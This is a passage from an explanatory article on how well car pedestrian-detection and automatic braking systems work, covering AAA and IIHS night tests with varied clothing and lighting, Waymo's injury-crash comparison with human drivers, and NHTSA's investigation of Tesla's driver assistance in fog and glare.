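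The reduction in deaths is probably smaller than 25%, since about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

Early track tests had pointed the same way. In 2019 AAA, the American motoring association, tested four mid-sized cars of that model year. In daylight at 20 mph, the cars avoided an adult crossing the road in 40% of runs and hit a child stepping out from between parked cars in 89%. At 30 mph the systems were largely ineffective, and at night none reacted to the adult. Those cars are now seven years old, so the results are more useful as a baseline than as a description of current models.

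Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, has scored pedestrian braking since 2016 and added night tests in 2018. It awards points rather than requiring a pass in every run, so a car can earn some for slowing down even if it still hits the test dummy. The US standard, FMVSS 127, gives no credit for slowing down, although a slower impact is much less likely to kill.

### Night, reflective clothing and a dummy 240 pixels tall

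The best public evidence on why these systems fail at night comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark, varying the dummy's clothing and the crosswalk lighting. The table shows how much two of the cars, using low beams, slowed on average before reaching the dummy. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks.

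| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

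The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every run but one, and in that one it slowed by more than 80%.

Distance doesn't explain any of these failures. A car at 25 mph with a 0.5-second delay needs 14.5 metres to stop, and at that distance an adult is about 240 pixels tall in the example camera's image and 80 in the shrunken one. Even with a 1.5-second delay, the adult is 136 pixels tall at full resolution when the car must detect them, so it isn't clear that more pixels would have helped.

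Headlights explain some of it. With no street lighting, switching from low to high beams increased the CR-V's speed reduction for the dummy in black from 0% to 40%, and the CX-5's from 30% to 68%. In the simple low-beam model from earlier, the beam lights only the lowest 55 centimetres of someone 14.5 metres away. Thermal cameras would be less affected by poor lighting.

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips, under any lighting. Road workers wear similar strips because drivers quickly recognise the moving pattern as a person. David Kidd, who led the study, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors. The images may have been overexposed around the strips, or the detectors may have been trained on too few images of people dressed that way. The tests recorded only what the whole car did, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

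White clothing also gave odd results, with the CR-V slowing by 95% at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux. Such reversals suggest the averages come from few runs and are noisy. The zeros for reflective strips are more convincing because they were the same in every condition.

Three models can't represent all cars on sale, but the Forester shows that a production car from 2023 could already handle nearly all of these cases at 25 mph. Results also depend heavily on the details of the test. The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in IIHS's standard night test, where the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. FMVSS 127 also specifies a standard dummy, so a car could comply with the rule and still hit a road worker.

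### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Robotaxis have more sensors than ordinary cars, and their operators choose where and when they run. Waymo has driven the most miles and published the most about its driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than the estimate for human drivers in the same cities.

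The researchers work for Waymo, but the crash reports behind the robotaxi figures are public. The human rate is adjusted upward for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which the researchers estimate at about 32% of the total. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about a third lower, and the reduction would still be about 88%.

Deaths are too rare for a comparison of this kind. Americans drove roughly 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, or about 460 million miles for each pedestrian death. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to kill 0.12 pedestrians over 56.7 million miles, so a record of no deaths over that distance would be very weak evidence of a lower rate. As a rule of thumb, a fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between deaths, or around 1.4 billion miles, without one before its rate is convincingly lower. City streets have more pedestrians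 than the national average road, so a fair urban comparison might need fewer miles.

The injury figures also provide little evidence about detection range, because they cover surface streets, not freeways. By the earlier calculation, a car at 72 km/h (45 mph) on a dry road needs 59 metres to stop with a 1.5-second delay. A robotaxi could therefore have excellent results on these streets even if its detector found nobody beyond 80 metres.

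A low crash rate may also come partly from things other than better detection. The cars obey speed limits, can't be distracted by a phone, and can slow down near parked cars before anyone appears. Crash counts can't separate these effects from those of detection. The child whom a Waymo car hit in Santa Monica was hidden until the last second, so even a perfect long-range detector would not have prevented that crash.

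The stable detection distance described earlier would be better evidence, if reported with the car's speed, the light and the weather. Operators have these data in their driving logs. The crash reports that NHTSA requires include the car's speed and the lighting but not the detection distance, and they don't cover cases where the car detected a pedestrian late and narrowly missed them.

### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

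Fog, low sun and dust all shorten a camera's range, and Tesla's driver-assistance system relies on cameras alone. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million cars with the version Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes on city streets and highways while a human supervises. The investigation followed four crashes in which cars using the system had entered areas where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

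The agency set out to examine whether the system can detect that visibility has dropped and respond appropriately. This is a different ability from finding a pedestrian. A camera that can't see far enough still produces an image, and the detector may output no boxes, giving the planner the same input as an empty road.

The haze formula from earlier implies that when visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 97 metres away keeps only about 5% of their contrast. A car at 100 km/h needs that distance to stop on a dry road with a 1.5-second delay. At 50 km/h it needs 35 metres, and a pedestrian at that distance keeps about 35% of their contrast. A car that recognises fog can therefore slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. FMVSS 127 doesn't test for this, because NHTSA runs no tests in fog, smoke or rain. It does require the car to alert the driver when obstructed sensors, or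 a change the system makes to its own performance, prevent it from meeting the standard.
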